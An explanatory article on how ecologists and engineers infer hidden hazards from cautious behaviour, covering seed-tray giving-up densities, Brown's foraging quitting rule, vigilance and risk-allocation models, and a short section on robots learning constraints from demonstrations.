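# Inferring hidden hazards from the caution of animals, people and demonstrators

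## How caution can reveal danger, and why it can mislead

A mouse feeding from a tray of seeds on open ground often stops sooner, and leaves more food, than it would under a bush, even when no owl or fox is in sight. Ecologists infer from the uneaten seeds that the mouse perceives the open ground as more dangerous. By repeating the measurement across a landscape, they can estimate where the danger lies without seeing a predator or finding a carcass.

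People make the same inference outside ecology. Ski guides' choices of slope can be evidence about avalanche terrain, drivers' braking about pedestrians hidden from view, and unused fields about landmines. Engineers have also written programs that infer from records of a person performing a task which situations the person was avoiding.

A hazard is something that can cause harm at a place or in a state, whether or not anyone knows of it. A state is a situation, such as a car's position and speed. A hazard map estimates how dangerous each place or state is. An observer looking for hazards sees behaviour, which follows perceived risk, meaning how dangerous the animal or person thinks the place is. That perception can be wrong, as when a mouse misjudges an open field or a guide misjudges a slope.

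Caution can be justified at a site where no predator is present. *Limited spatial response to direct predation risk by African herbivores* (2016) distinguishes the chance of meeting a lion at a spot from the chance that a lion makes a kill there. The surroundings partly determine whether an attack succeeds, so prey may have good reason to avoid a place where attacks are more likely to succeed, even when the lions are elsewhere.

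### From terrain to behaviour

*The landscape of fear conceptual framework* (Bleicher, 2017) traces the phrase "landscape of fear" to the ecologist John Laundré in 2001. The phrase refers to how an animal's perceived risk varies across space. Bleicher reviewed nearly eighty papers and judged that about 27% of them defined it differently, some as a feature of the environment itself.

*Landscapes of Fear* (Gaynor, Brown and colleagues, 2019) describes a chain from the physical landscape to animal behaviour. The physical landscape shapes the actual risk of predation, which shapes the risk that animals perceive. This perceived risk is the landscape of fear proper, and it shapes where animals go and what precautions they take there. The relationship between risk and response is nonlinear, so twice the danger need not produce twice the caution. An ecologist who infers danger from uneaten seeds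 has to work backwards along this chain.

Four signs of caution do most of the work at the behavioural end:

- Vigilance is time or attention that an animal takes from another activity to watch for danger.
- Giving-up density is the amount of food left in a patch when a forager stops feeding there.
- Flight initiation distance is how near a threat comes before the animal runs.
- Avoidance is using a place less than its food, water or convenience would lead one to expect.

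All of these signs of caution are easy to measure. For *Elephant Rewilding Indirectly Affects Rodent Site‐Use and Behavior* (2026), researchers mixed thirty peanut halves into each tray of sand, set the trays out in the afternoon on open ground and among fallen wood, and counted what remained the next morning. The results are harder to interpret, because every step in the inference from caution to danger can fail.

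How risky a terrain is depends on which predator hunts there. Dense vegetation helps an animal that stalks its prey, while open ground is supposed to suit wolves, which run their prey down, though this rule is unreliable. Sand, Jamieson and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral effects of wolf presence on moose habitat selection*, cite earlier Scandinavian work in which the risk that wolves would kill a moose was 10 to 20 times higher in clear-cuts and young forest than in other habitats. Bogs are as open as clear-cuts but were not among the risky places, so anyone who judged danger by openness would have wrongly marked them as dangerous.

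Perceived risk can differ from actual risk because it depends on the information an animal has, and animals differ in what they can detect and what they treat as a threat. Bleicher describes an experiment that brought desert rodents from two continents into a common arena and exposed them to vipers and barn owls. Mojave Desert rodents, which evolved alongside heat-sensing vipers, organised their feeding mainly around the snakes. Negev rodents evolved with snakes that cannot see in the dark. They avoided the vipers' ambush sites on nights with vipers alone, but when an owl was present they avoided its flight paths instead. The two groups therefore had different landscapes of fear, even though they faced the same predators in the same arena. Prey can also lose their defences altogether where people have wiped out their predators, and may then fear the wrong places or none.

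An animal's behaviour depends on more than perceived risk, because hunger, thirst, company and the available alternatives all change how much danger it will accept. *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions* (2026) gives an example using phantom decoys, which are attractive options that the chooser can perceive but cannot take. Without decoys, the odds that food remained were 97% higher in risky trays than in safe ones. With decoys, those odds fell by 51% in the risky trays and did not change in the safe ones. The proposed explanation is that the decoys changed the missed opportunity cost, the value of what a forager could be doing elsewhere. A researcher unaware of the decoys would have concluded that the risky trays had become safer.

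Avoidance is especially easy to misread in this way. A rich food source can draw animals to a spot that is no safer than before, as Bleicher points out, and a poor one can leave safe ground empty. *Remotely‐Sensed Game Trails Are a Behavioral Footprint* (2025) reports few game trails and little dung in open and semi-open savanna, which could be due to poor grazing or fear. It also reports that zebras spent significantly more time on vigilance in those little-used places. Poor grazing alone would not obviously make zebras more vigilant, so fear is the likelier explanation, though poor grazing may still have contributed.

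Two signs of caution can also agree with each other and still not show where predators live. In *Zebra Risk Perception in a Landscape of Fear*, Chen, Blumstein and colleagues (2025) watched 1,257 zebras on a ranch in northern Tanzania, checking each animal every ten seconds for two minutes. In a separate test, one person in the same clothes each time walked towards 90 herds from about 200 metres away. Neither vigilance nor flight distance differed much between the lions' range and the land outside it. Yet zebras in both areas raised their heads more when a loudspeaker played a lion's roar, so they evidently recognised the threat. Either their everyday watchfulness did not reflect where lions lived, or the map of the lions' range was wrong, since it was based on 23 sightings over about five years.

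An animal's caution also depends on its physical ability to escape. Nebel and Ydenberg (2005), in *Differential predator escape performance contributes to a latitudinal sex ratio cline*, distinguish the danger of a site from an individual's vulnerability, meaning how well it can escape an attack. They studied western sandpipers, small shorebirds that falcons hunt, at wintering sites from California to Panama. Southern flocks stayed in the air longer after an attack, although the number of attacks per hour did not change with latitude. Nebel and Ydenberg suggest that the southern birds are poorer escapers and depend more on long flights, but they acknowledge that better feeding in the south could produce the same pattern. Under either explanation, an observer who used time in the air to estimate the rate of falcon attacks would have wrongly concluded that attacks were more frequent in the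 south.

### Why deaths are not a simple substitute

Counting deaths instead of observing behaviour can also mislead, because recorded harm depends on exposure as well as hazard. Exposure is how much time agents spend where a hazard could harm them. PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a page from the United Nations' disaster-risk office, describes the limiting case, in which a hazard strikes where nothing is exposed and so creates no risk.

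For prey, the ecologists Lima and Dill wrote the relationship as a formula, which *Beyond the encounter* (2022) restates in a study of elk:

P(death) = 1 − exp(−αdT)

Here α is the rate at which the animal meets predators, d is the chance that a meeting kills it, and T is the time it spends exposed. Suppose an elk in a meadow meets a predator once every 50 hours on average, and half of all meetings are fatal. An elk that spends 100 hours there has a 63% chance of dying. An elk that spends one hour there has a 1% chance, and an elk that never enters has none. The meadow is equally deadly in all three cases. If every elk in the valley knows about the danger and stays away, there may be no deaths there.

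Hillman and Adams report in *Children's Freedom and Safety* (1992) that British road accidents were killing half as many children a year as in 1923, although traffic had increased more than 25-fold. In 1971, 80% of English seven- and eight-year-olds went to school without an adult, but by 1990 only 9% did. Hillman and Adams attribute this drop mainly to parents' fear of traffic. Adams makes the same argument in *Risky Business* (1999) about residential streets with fast traffic and good accident records, where parents forbid children to cross, old people are afraid to, and fit adults cross quickly and carefully. Better medical treatment and better cars must account for some of the national fall in deaths, so the figures do not isolate the effect of keeping children indoors. But because children were also less exposed to traffic, the fall does not prove that the roads had become safer places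 for a child to play.

Eleonora's falcons catch fewer than 0.05% of the roughly five billion birds that cross the Mediterranean, and many ecologists had concluded that predators matter little to migrants. *Effects of predator landscapes on the evolutionary ecology of routing* (Ydenberg, Butler and Lank, 2007) argues that deaths could be rare either because the danger is low or because the birds' routes and timing protect them from a high danger. Telling these apart requires an estimate of how many more birds would die if they took no precautions, which is hard to obtain because there may be no birds that take none. The argument makes few deaths compatible with almost any level of danger, so it removes an objection to the importance of falcons but provides no evidence that they are important.

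Dividing deaths by exposure partly corrects the error. *Habitat Selection and Risk of Predation* (2013) does this for roe deer living with lynx. For each habitat, it divides the distance from kill sites to that habitat by the average distance from the deer's locations to it. A ratio of 1 means that kills are as close to the habitat as the deer usually are. A ratio below 1 means that kills are closer, so the habitat is dangerous for the amount of use it gets. But this method gives no answer for ground that deer never approach, and it doesn't account for how alert they are in the places they do approach. A deer that feeds nervously at a forest edge lowers its chance of death there, which makes the edge look safer than it would be for a careless animal.

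### How much one cautious agent should count for

Caution and recorded harm are both evidence about a hazard, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the weight that a piece of evidence deserves. Take a stretch of road with a 10% prior chance of a hazard, prior meaning before anyone observes anything. Suppose an agent (any animal, person or machine that acts) slows down there with probability 0.8 if there is a hazard and 0.2 if there is not. Then one agent slows down:

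P(hazard | slows) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

So a hazard is still less likely than not, because hazards are rare in this example and false alarms on safe roads outnumber true alarms on dangerous ones.

The prior odds of a hazard are 1 to 9. An agent is four times as likely to slow down when there is a hazard as when there isn't, so seeing one agent slow multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, which is the 31% above. If a second agent judges the road independently and also slows, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. If the first agent had instead driven on at full speed, the chance of a hazard would have dropped from 10% to about 3%.

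If the second agent merely copies the first, it slows whenever the first one slows, whether or not there is a hazard, so its slowing multiplies the odds by one and the estimate stays at 31%. Adding a hundred copiers would not change the estimate either. If the second agent copies half the time and otherwise judges for itself, the estimate rises to 40%. Chen and colleagues had this problem with their zebras. When one animal ran, the others usually ran too, so they recorded a single flight distance for each herd instead of treating every fleeing zebra as independent evidence. Agents that never see one another can also fail to be independent, for instance if the same harmless shadow alarms them both.

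The breaks in Gaynor's chain change the two probabilities in the calculation. Ignorance or hunger lowers the 0.8, since the agent may continue into real danger. Other reasons for slowing, such as a bend or a fine view, raise the 0.2. If agents slowed on 60% of safe roads, one slowing agent would raise the chance of a hazard only from 10% to 13%. Mapping hazards from caution therefore requires estimates of both probabilities, which depend on having at least some places already known to be hazardous or safe.

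### Why a machine might want the map

Many learning machines improve by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward, a numerical measure of what the machine is trying to achieve, and the machine tries actions and keeps those that score well. A robot learning this way near a staircase would have to fall to discover the danger, and the fall could damage it. It could instead learn from a demonstrator, an agent whose behaviour the learner observes and learns from. With records of people avoiding the stairwell, the robot could learn of the hazard without falling.

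The robot often needs to learn a constraint from those records, meaning a rule that forbids certain states or actions whatever the reward. A low reward for the stairwell would only discourage the robot, since a large enough reward on the far side could outweigh it. Inverse constraint learning means inferring such a rule from the behaviour of a demonstrator who obeys it. The basic clue is reward that the demonstrator passed up. If a shorter path across the room would have earned the demonstrator more reward, but the demonstrator never took it, something may have ruled it out.

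A detour suggests a hazard only if we know what the demonstrator wanted, just as empty savanna suggests fear only if we know the grazing there is good. A person who walks the long way round may be avoiding a weak floor or collecting the post. Even a route that is safe for the person may be unsafe for a robot, because a floor that holds a 70-kilogram person may give way under a 200-kilogram robot.

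## How seed trays measure the food animals demand for taking a risk

Seed trays make it easier to infer what an animal wants, because the experimenter controls how much food they contain and how hard it is to find. If an animal leaves more food in one of two identical trays, the difference must come from the surroundings or the animal.

### How the experiment works

The experimenter mixes a measured amount of food into a tray of sand or sifted soil. As the animal eats, the remaining food gets harder to find in the sand, so the animal finds less each minute than it did the minute before. On a bare dish, it could eat at a steady rate down to the last seed, and the leftovers would show little about why it left. *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions*, the mouse experiment with unreachable food, cites earlier work showing that the last tenth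 of the seeds can take more than three times as long to find as the first half.

In *Is density-dependent resource harvest a reliable habitat indicator for conservation and management?*, Morris and Mukherjee (2007) used seed trays to study red-backed voles in fenced enclosures in Ontario. Their trays were large plastic bottles with a three-centimetre hole, each holding 4 grams of millet in 1.5 litres of fine sand. At every station, one bottle lay under an alder or a pine and another lay in the open a metre or two away, close enough for the same voles to visit both. The voles had a week to learn that the bottles contained food. The researchers then left the bottles out for 48 hours at a time, sieved the sand and weighed the remaining millet to a hundredth of a gram.

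That remaining weight, the giving-up density, averaged 3.20 grams in the open and 2.85 grams under cover. In the alder forest, where the canopy closed over every bottle, the voles treated "open" and covered bottles alike.

The ecologist Joel Brown had set out the method two decades earlier in *Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition* (1988). He offered four species of Arizona rodent 3 grams of millet in 3 litres of sifted soil, under bushes and in the open. Footprints in the soil showed which species had fed. The amount of millet left differed consistently between species and between bush and open ground.

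Animals might leave different amounts of seed under bushes and in the open for reasons other than predators, such as temperature. Brown, Kotler and colleagues (1988) tested the predator explanation in *The effects of owl predation on the foraging behavior of heteromyid rodents* by adding live barn owls. Two species of pocket mouse and one kangaroo rat left more seed when owls were present and shifted their feeding towards the bushes. Extra light, an indirect sign of danger, also tended to reduce feeding, but less strongly.

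For a recent field trial, we can return to the peanut trays in *Elephant Rewilding Indirectly Affects Rodent Site‐Use and Behavior*. At each of eight sites in a South African reserve, the researchers put three trays inside a tree that elephants had pushed over and three in the open, and refilled them for three nights. Each set of three trays therefore started the night with 90 peanut halves. On average 74 remained among the wood and 80 in the open. (The paper's results give these figures as "per tray", but a tray held only 30 halves.)

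The animals ate 16 halves among the wood and 10 in the open, though they left only about 8% more in the open. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% interval running from less than one extra half left in the open to almost twelve. The researchers conclude that the mice, mostly Natal multimammate mice, felt safer among the wood. But fallen wood also provides nests and stores of food, and a mouse that lives in a log may feed there because it is close to home. To tell whether a mouse feeds there for safety or convenience, ecologists need a theory of when a forager should stop feeding.

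### The quitting rule

Brown's 1988 rule is that a forager should leave a patch when its harvest rate has fallen to the sum of three costs:

H = C + P + MOC

H is the harvest rate when the animal leaves, for example in grams of seed per hour. C is the metabolic cost, the energy the animal burns searching and keeping warm. P is the foraging cost of predation, the extra harvest rate the animal demands for accepting the risk of being killed. MOC is the missed opportunity cost of not being elsewhere. All four have the same units, so the rule expresses the animal's fear as a harvest rate.

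The rule follows from asking whether one more moment in the tray is worthwhile. Let F be the animal's fitness if it survives, which we can think of as the number of offspring it can still expect. Let ∂F/∂e be the marginal value of energy, meaning how much one more gram of seed adds to F. Let μ be the rate at which the animal expects to be killed while feeding, and p its chance of surviving the whole foraging period. A moment longer in the tray has three effects on expected fitness, per unit of time:

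- The animal gains H − C in energy, which is worth p(H − C)(∂F/∂e), because only a survivor can use it.
- It risks losing everything at rate μ, which costs it pμF.
- It gives up some other activity. Call the fitness value of that time Φ.

Staying pays while the gain exceeds the two losses. As the tray empties, H falls until they balance:

p(H − C)(∂F/∂e) = pμF + Φ

Dividing both sides by p(∂F/∂e) and moving C across gives the rule in full, which Morris and Mukherjee print in equivalent notation:

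H = C + μF/(∂F/∂e) + Φ/(p ∂F/∂e)

The foraging cost of predation is P = μF/(∂F/∂e), where μ is the death rate, F is the forager's fitness and ∂F/∂e is the marginal value of energy. The ratio F/(∂F/∂e) is what the animal's life is worth in seed. Suppose a mouse can expect two more offspring, and each gram of seed adds a thousandth of an offspring. Its life is then worth 2,000 grams. If it has a 1 in 400 chance of being killed each hour it feeds in the open, it should demand 2,000/400 = 5 extra grams an hour for feeding there.

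*Hazardous duty pay and the foraging cost of predation* (2004) compares this extra harvest to the bonus that people earn for dangerous work. An animal demands a larger bonus when the danger is greater, and also when it is in good condition, because it then has more to lose and gains less from another seed. The claim is that natural selection favours animals that behave roughly as if they calculated this trade-off. The term μ can only represent the danger as the animal perceives it.

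The missed opportunity cost can be negative. Brown, Kotler and Bouskila (2001), in *Ecology of fear*, consider a gerbil whose only alternative to foraging is resting in its burrow. Resting uses energy without providing any, so the gerbil should forage for slightly less food than the metabolic and predation costs would suggest.

Researchers can separate these costs if they know the harvest rate. *Foraging under predation* (1994) did this for four desert rodents, two from the Sonoran Desert and two from the Negev. It converted the amount of seed left in the trays into harvest rates in joules per minute, then took the energy costs from published measurements of the animals' physiology. Energy made up 24% of the total foraging cost for Merriam's kangaroo rat, 19% for the round-tailed ground squirrel, 16% for the greater Egyptian sand gerbil and 13% for Allenby's gerbil. The study attributed the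 rest to predation. The difference in predation cost between bush and open ground was often at least twice the animal's total energy cost.

Those predation figures come from subtraction, so they depend on the assumption that missed opportunity costs were zero or negative. If the animals had something better to do than feed from trays, the figures are too high because they include the value of those missed opportunities. The comparison between bush and open ground is more reliable, because an animal gives up much the same opportunities in either place.

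### From grams left to grams per hour

Leftovers are in grams and costs are in grams per hour, so a conversion needs the relation between the food in a tray and the rate at which an animal can harvest it. A common choice, which Brown and colleagues use for their gerbils, is Holling's disc equation:

H(G) = aG/(1 + ahG)

G is the food remaining, a is how efficiently the animal searches, and h is the time it needs to handle each gram it finds. Handling limits the harvest when food is plentiful, and searching limits it when food is scarce.

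Take an invented animal with a = 0.002 per second and h = 100 seconds per gram. It leaves 0.5 grams in a tray under a bush and 1.5 grams in one in the open. Its harvest rates on leaving are

under the bush: 0.002 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.00091 grams per second, or 3.3 grams per hour

in the open: 0.002 × 1.5 / (1 + 0.2 × 1.5) = 0.00231 grams per second, or 8.3 grams per hour

If the metabolic and missed opportunity costs are the same in both places, the animal demands about 5 more grams of seed an hour to feed in the open. It takes about eight minutes to reduce the seed in a tray from 3 grams to 1.5 grams. Reducing it to 0.5 grams would take almost eleven more minutes and yield only one more gram, which is too little for the animal to keep feeding in the open.

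If the animal is hungry and each gram is worth twice as much to it, its life is worth half as many grams, so the 5 grams an hour falls to 2.5. Suppose for simplicity that the bush is completely safe and that the other costs stay fixed. The animal now leaves the open tray when its harvest rate falls to 5.8 grams an hour, and solving the equation for G gives about 0.96 grams. Hunger has cut the leftovers in the open by more than a third and, like the decoys, made the open ground look safer, although the danger is unchanged.

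Feeding experiments show the same effect in the other direction. In *Patch Use by Gerbils in a Risky Environment*, the experimenter gave some gerbils in a large outdoor aviary dishes of extra seed and exposed them to barn owls. Gerbils with extra food spent less time foraging and left more seed in the trays. They also reacted more strongly to the difference between bush and open ground that night, and to owls on the following night. The quitting rule predicts this stronger reaction because hunger divides the whole cost of predation. If the gerbils had simply been full, they would have left more seed everywhere without changing their response to danger.

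Animals value food for future meals as well as present ones. In *Food Storability and the Foraging Behavior of Fox Squirrels (Sciurus niger)*, Kotler, Brown and Hickey gave wild squirrels extra food and measured what they left in separate trays. Food that the squirrels could not store raised the leftovers most, while highly storable food raised them less, evidently because squirrels that can bury their surplus still have a use for more.

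### Leaving early or watching more

So far the animal's only defence has been to leave. *Vigilance, patch use and habitat selection* (Brown, 1999) adds a second defence to the rule, which is to stay and look up from time to time. Watching for danger lowers the risk of death but also slows the harvest, so a forager has to choose how much to watch and when to leave.

Brown, Laundré and Gurung (1999), in *The Ecology of Fear*, write the death rate as

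μ = m/(k + bu)

Here m is how often the animal meets a predator, and u is the share of its time that it spends watching. The number 1/k is how deadly a meeting is for an animal that never watches, and b is how much watching helps. If the tray would yield f grams an hour to an animal that never looked up, a watchful one gets (1 − u)f. Watching a little more costs f in lost harvest and saves mbV/(k + bu)² in predation cost, where V is the value of the animal's life in seed. The best level of watching makes the two equal:

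u* = √(mV/(bf)) − k/b

Vigilance is highest when watching for predators is moderately effective. If watching hardly helps, as in dense cover that hides an attacker until too late, it isn't worthwhile and the animal should not watch at all. If watching works extremely well, a rare glance is enough.

The table applies this to the invented animal. In every row, the animal meets a predator once in 400 hours, a meeting is always fatal if the animal never watches (k = 1), and its life is worth 2,000 grams of seed. Its other costs are 3.3 grams an hour, as at the safe bush. The rows differ only in how much watching helps.

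| How much watching helps | Time spent watching when it leaves | Death rate at that point | Food left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all (b = 0.5) | 0% | one in 400 hours | 1.5 g |
| Moderately (b = 8) | 19% | one in about 1,000 hours | 1.1 g |
| Extremely (b = 800) | 4% | one in about 13,000 hours | 0.55 g |

Ranking the three places by how much food the animal leaves puts them in the correct order of danger. Ranking them by how often it looks up would make the middle place seem the most dangerous and the other two nearly the same, even though the place where it never looks up is more than thirty times as deadly as the place where it watches 4% of the time.

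Experiments with real animals show how much the effectiveness of watching matters. When experimenters kept Allenby's gerbils from watching properly, the gerbils left more food. Nubian ibex with blocked sightlines also left more food, but spent more time watching too. The model can explain the ibex's behaviour if their watching normally works very well, which would put them near the bottom row of the table. Blocking their view would then move them towards the middle row, where they have to watch more and still face more danger.

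Brown gives two reasons for a high giving-up density. One is time allocation, in which an animal may stay only if it can harvest food at a higher rate. The other is vigilance, in which it may harvest more slowly from the same density of food because it keeps looking up. To tell these defences apart, researchers need to know how fast the animal harvests as well as how much food it leaves.

In the middle row, the animal leaves 1.1 grams, 0.6 grams more than under the safe bush. When it stops, it is harvesting 5.3 grams an hour, including the time it spends watching. An animal that never looked up would be harvesting at that rate with 0.86 grams left. So 0.36 grams of the difference comes from demanding a better harvest rate, and the remaining 0.24 grams comes from harvesting more slowly while watching.

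Researchers can distinguish vigilance from early departure by timing animals in the tray. Some have fitted gerbils with electronic tags that log their arrivals and departures, then drawn harvest curves from the times and the leftover food. A lower curve in the open means the animal is harvesting more slowly, which suggests vigilance if the food and sand are identical. If the curves are the same but the animal leaves more food behind in the open, it is managing the danger by leaving early. In the elephant study, the researchers tried to score vigilance from video but saw it at only three of the eight sites and dropped it from the analysis. Under Brown's model, seeing so little vigilance is not evidence that the mice felt safe.

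### Seven ways to misread a tray

Because the harvest curve bends, equal differences in leftovers do not mean equal differences in the harvest rate animals demand. For the invented animal, the gap between 0.5 and 1.5 grams represents 5 grams an hour, but the gap between 1.5 and 2.5 grams represents only 3.7. A map drawn in grams would therefore exaggerate differences among dangerous places relative to safe ones. Converting leftovers to harvest rates corrects this if someone has measured the curve. Morris and Mukherjee use a logarithm of the leftovers as an approximation. Conversion does not help when animals empty a tray, since that shows only that the rate they demanded was too low to make them stop early. Researchers can address this with a pilot study, adjusting the amounts of food and sand until animals regularly eat some of the food but not all of it.

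Other conditions besides hunger change how much a seed is worth to an animal. Gerbils with parasites leave more food, apparently because they spend time grooming, while gerbils in the breeding season leave less. Mice fighting an immune challenge also leave less, and are less choosy about where they feed. If one valley has more breeding animals than the next, its trays will make it look safer. Researchers can trap animals during the experiment to compare their age, weight and breeding condition. Pairing trays within one animal's range also helps, although hunger still shrinks the difference between the two trays, as it did in the worked example.

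The food left in a tray also depends on its most persistent visitor. Suppose ten mice visit the open tray in one night. Nine would stop feeding with 1.5 grams left, but one hungry mouse continues until only 0.96 grams remain. The experimenter finds 0.96 grams in the morning and infers a predation cost half as large as it is for the other nine mice. A tray with many visitors is also more likely to receive an unusually hungry or bold one, so an area can look safer just because more animals feed there. Cameras or tags can identify the last animal to feed and show when the others gave up.

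Feeding in a group can reduce an animal's danger, because a predator can take only some of the members and more eyes may spot it sooner. In each of three tray experiments with two species of rat, animals that fed alone left more food on average than animals in groups. If rats gather more often under cover, some of the apparent safety of cover comes from the company. But companions also compete for food. Gerbils at high densities fight more and leave more food, and spice finches gather fewer seeds in large flocks than alone. Because company can have either effect, researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. They need video of which animals fed together, and ideally they should compare only solitary visits.

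Population density can also affect foraging at the trays by making food scarce elsewhere. In 2005 Morris and Mukherjee found that voles left less millet when their enclosures were more crowded, as one would expect of hungrier animals. In 2006 they found no such relation. They suggest that rain had revived the vegetation shortly beforehand, so voles that stayed at a tray missed more fresh food nearby. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it rests on two summers. Even so, it shows why researchers who compare trays from different years should also measure the wild food.

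The choice of food and sand can make animals seem more or less afraid than they are. In *Phantom decoys*, the odds that food remained were two and a half times as high for barley as for sunflower kernels, which mice prefer. In enclosures without decoys, mice clearly left more sunflower in risky trays than in safe ones. With barley the difference was smaller, and the data were compatible with no difference. Had the researchers used only barley, they might have concluded that the mice were not afraid of open ground. Very attractive food in loose sand can also hide fear, because animals may clear the trays despite the danger. Plant toxins make animals leave more food, which can look like fear. The best food and material also vary by species. In South Africa, rock elephant shrews did best with mealworms among pebbles and Namaqua mice with millet in sand. Researchers therefore have to test foods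 and materials for each new species, then use the same ones at every location they map.

Poor food also leads to untouched trays, which are hard to interpret. An animal may have judged the place too dangerous, or it may never have found the tray. Morris and Mukherjee left out any pair in which the voles had ignored a tray, and had to drop one old-field enclosure almost entirely. When they included the ignored trays, the difference between open and covered ground remained, but the differences between enclosures disappeared. Leaving out untouched trays can remove the most frightening places from a map, but if they are included, places the animals overlooked can appear dangerous. A camera or a smooth patch of sand around the tray can show whether anything came near.

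Researchers refill the trays every day, which makes them unlike most natural food sources. Ecologists call this the "magic pudding" effect, after a pudding in an Australian children's story that grows back whenever someone cuts a slice. Animals learn where the food is and that it will return, so they may eat more of it than they would in a wild patch. In the decoy experiment, the odds that food remained fell by 35% from one night to the next, although the mice had already had time to get used to the trays. A researcher who tested the bushes in the first week and the open ground in the second could mistake this learning for a sign that the open ground was safer. Putting trays in both places on the same nights avoids that error, and records of visits over time show whether animals are still learning. Some species, including Namib Desert gerbils, seem not to change how much food they leave when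 patches become predictable.

Animals can also reduce the danger of feeding in a place without leaving it. Cotton rats and eastern chipmunks listen to the alarm calls of other species, which lets them feed longer while keeping watch less themselves. Deer mice feeding near fire ants change how they handle food and still leave little behind. In such cases, two places may have the same giving-up density even though one is more dangerous for an animal that lacks these behaviors, and a map based on leftovers would miss the difference. The main remedy is direct observation, because sieving measures only how much food was removed, while video can show how the animal got it.

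Finally, a species other than the one being studied may eat the food. If a bird clears a tray at dawn, the site looks safe for mice even if they avoided it all night. Fences and covers keep out only some species, and not every visitor leaves tracks. *Human presence shifts the landscape of fear for a free‐living mammal* describes a more laborious solution for ground squirrels. The researchers set out about 100 plates on a ten-metre grid, each with 5 grams of millet in 2 litres of sand, from eight in the morning until noon. Observers sat in silence and noted which squirrels fed at each plate, for how long, and whether songbirds had fed there too. Ecologists need infrared cameras to get the same information about nocturnal animals.

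## Why caution depends on how long danger lasts

The quitting rule for seed trays gives each place a single death rate, as if a clearing were equally dangerous at every hour. But predators come and go, and an animal can postpone some of its feeding until they leave. The longer they stay, the less it can postpone. An animal that seldom meets a predator can hide until each one leaves, but if predators are nearby for most of the day, it has to feed while they are there or starve.

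Lima and Bednekoff (1999), in *Temporal variation in danger drives antipredator behavior*, modeled this problem. Their predation risk allocation hypothesis concerns how an animal divides feeding and caution between safer and more dangerous periods. The animal in the model must reach a certain size within a fixed time, or it leaves no offspring. Any precaution reduces how much it eats. It can tell safe periods from dangerous ones.

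Under the model, if dangerous periods become more dangerous relative to safe ones, an animal should shift its feeding to the safe periods, becoming more cautious in danger and less cautious in safety. If dangerous periods become longer or more frequent, it should become less cautious in both, because it has less safe time to make up for lost meals. Animals should therefore be most cautious when danger is brief and rare. This makes it harder to map hazards from behaviour, because animals that live among many predators may be less wary of each one than animals that live among few.

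### An illustration with numbers

A hypothetical animal shows how large the effect could be. Its feeding effort runs from 0, when it hides, to 1, when it feeds without ever looking up. Its death rate is the attack rate multiplied by the square of its effort, so doubling its effort quadruples its death rate. The square reflects the assumption that an animal loses more protection by giving up its last few glances than its first few. *Safety Cues Can Give Prey More Valuable Information Than Danger Cues* (Luttbeg, Ferrari and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of formula with an adjustable exponent.

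Attacks are four times as frequent in dangerous periods as in "safe" ones, and the animal must average an effort of 0.4 to get enough food. Let p be the share of time that is dangerous, a the attack rate in safe periods, and D and S the animal's effort in danger and in safety. Its average death rate is

4apD² + a(1 − p)S²

and its food requirement is

pD + (1 − p)S = 0.4

Each small addition to effort raises the death rate in proportion to 8aD in danger and 2aS in safety. If one of these were lower than the other, the animal could reduce its risk by moving some feeding into that kind of period. The best plan makes them equal, so S = 4D. Putting this into the food requirement gives

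D = 0.4 / (4 − 3p)

| Share of time that is dangerous | Effort in danger | Effort in safety | Average death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.17a |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.26a |
| 80% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40a |
| 90% | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50a |

The formula no longer applies after the third row, because by then the animal is feeding as hard as it can in the safe periods and has to find the rest of its food during the dangerous ones.

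The predator is equally dangerous in every row, but the animal feeds more than twice as hard near it when danger is present 80% of the time as when danger is present 10% of the time. An observer who compared two such valleys by how timid the animals were near predators would judge the 80% valley safer, although its animals die more than twice as often.

Counting deaths in each kind of period would also mislead the observer. In the first three rows, animals die at four times the rate in safe periods because they feed four times as hard then. Dividing deaths by the amount of feeding still hides the true difference, because it makes the two kinds of period look equally dangerous.

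The severity of the danger matters as well as its length. Suppose danger fills half the time. If attacks are equally frequent in the dangerous and safe periods, the animal's effort is 0.40 in both. If attacks are four times as frequent in the dangerous periods, its effort there falls to 0.16, and if they are sixteen times as frequent, it falls to 0.05. The second fourfold increase changes the animal's behaviour less than half as much as the first. Luttbeg, Ferrari and their co-authors likewise found that prey behaviour varied little when risk was high. Caution may therefore be a better guide to whether a place is safe or fairly dangerous than to whether it is fairly dangerous or deadly.

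Lima and Bednekoff also warned about a common kind of experiment, in which animals are kept in safe conditions and then briefly exposed to danger. The animals have plenty of safe time to eat, so they can be very cautious during the danger and still eat enough. Such experiments are likely to overstate how cautious the same animals would be in the wild. An experiment that adds owls to an otherwise safe aviary for a few nights could have this problem.

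### Tadpoles that did not follow the model

In *A test of the risk allocation hypothesis*, Van Buskirk, Müller and colleagues (2002) tested both predictions on pool frog tadpoles, which must reach a minimum size before their pond dries up or the season ends. They put groups of ten tadpoles in 80-litre tubs outdoors in Zürich. Some tubs also held dragonfly larvae, which eat tadpoles, in floating cages. The researchers fed the larvae other tadpoles so that the water carried chemical signs of predation.

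The researchers varied the severity of the danger by moving tadpoles every 24 hours between a tub with no dragonflies and a second tub with none, one or four. They varied how long the danger lasted by keeping tadpoles near one dragonfly for 17%, 50% or 83% of the time. After 18 days they began counting how many tadpoles in each tub were swimming or feeding and how many were still.

The tadpoles evidently detected the dragonflies, since they were 21% less active in tubs with dragonflies. They also became less active as the number of dragonflies rose. But they did not compensate by becoming more active in the safe tubs, and those that spent 83% of their time near a dragonfly were no bolder than those that spent 17%. Moving tadpoles between two safe tubs changed their activity only slightly, so the handling probably does not explain the result.

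The tadpoles grew fast even when danger filled 83% of their lives, so Van Buskirk and colleagues suggest that they could get enough food without feeding more during dangerous periods. The researchers expect risk allocation to matter more for animals that need much of the day to find food, such as some desert rodents and insect-eating birds.

The tadpoles' caution did reduce their growth, though. Those in the 83% group weighed 434 milligrams on average at the end, against 568 milligrams for tadpoles that never met a dragonfly and were not netted every day. An animal that followed the model would have taken more risks to protect its growth. The tadpoles stayed cautious, which makes sense if extra growth is useful but not essential.

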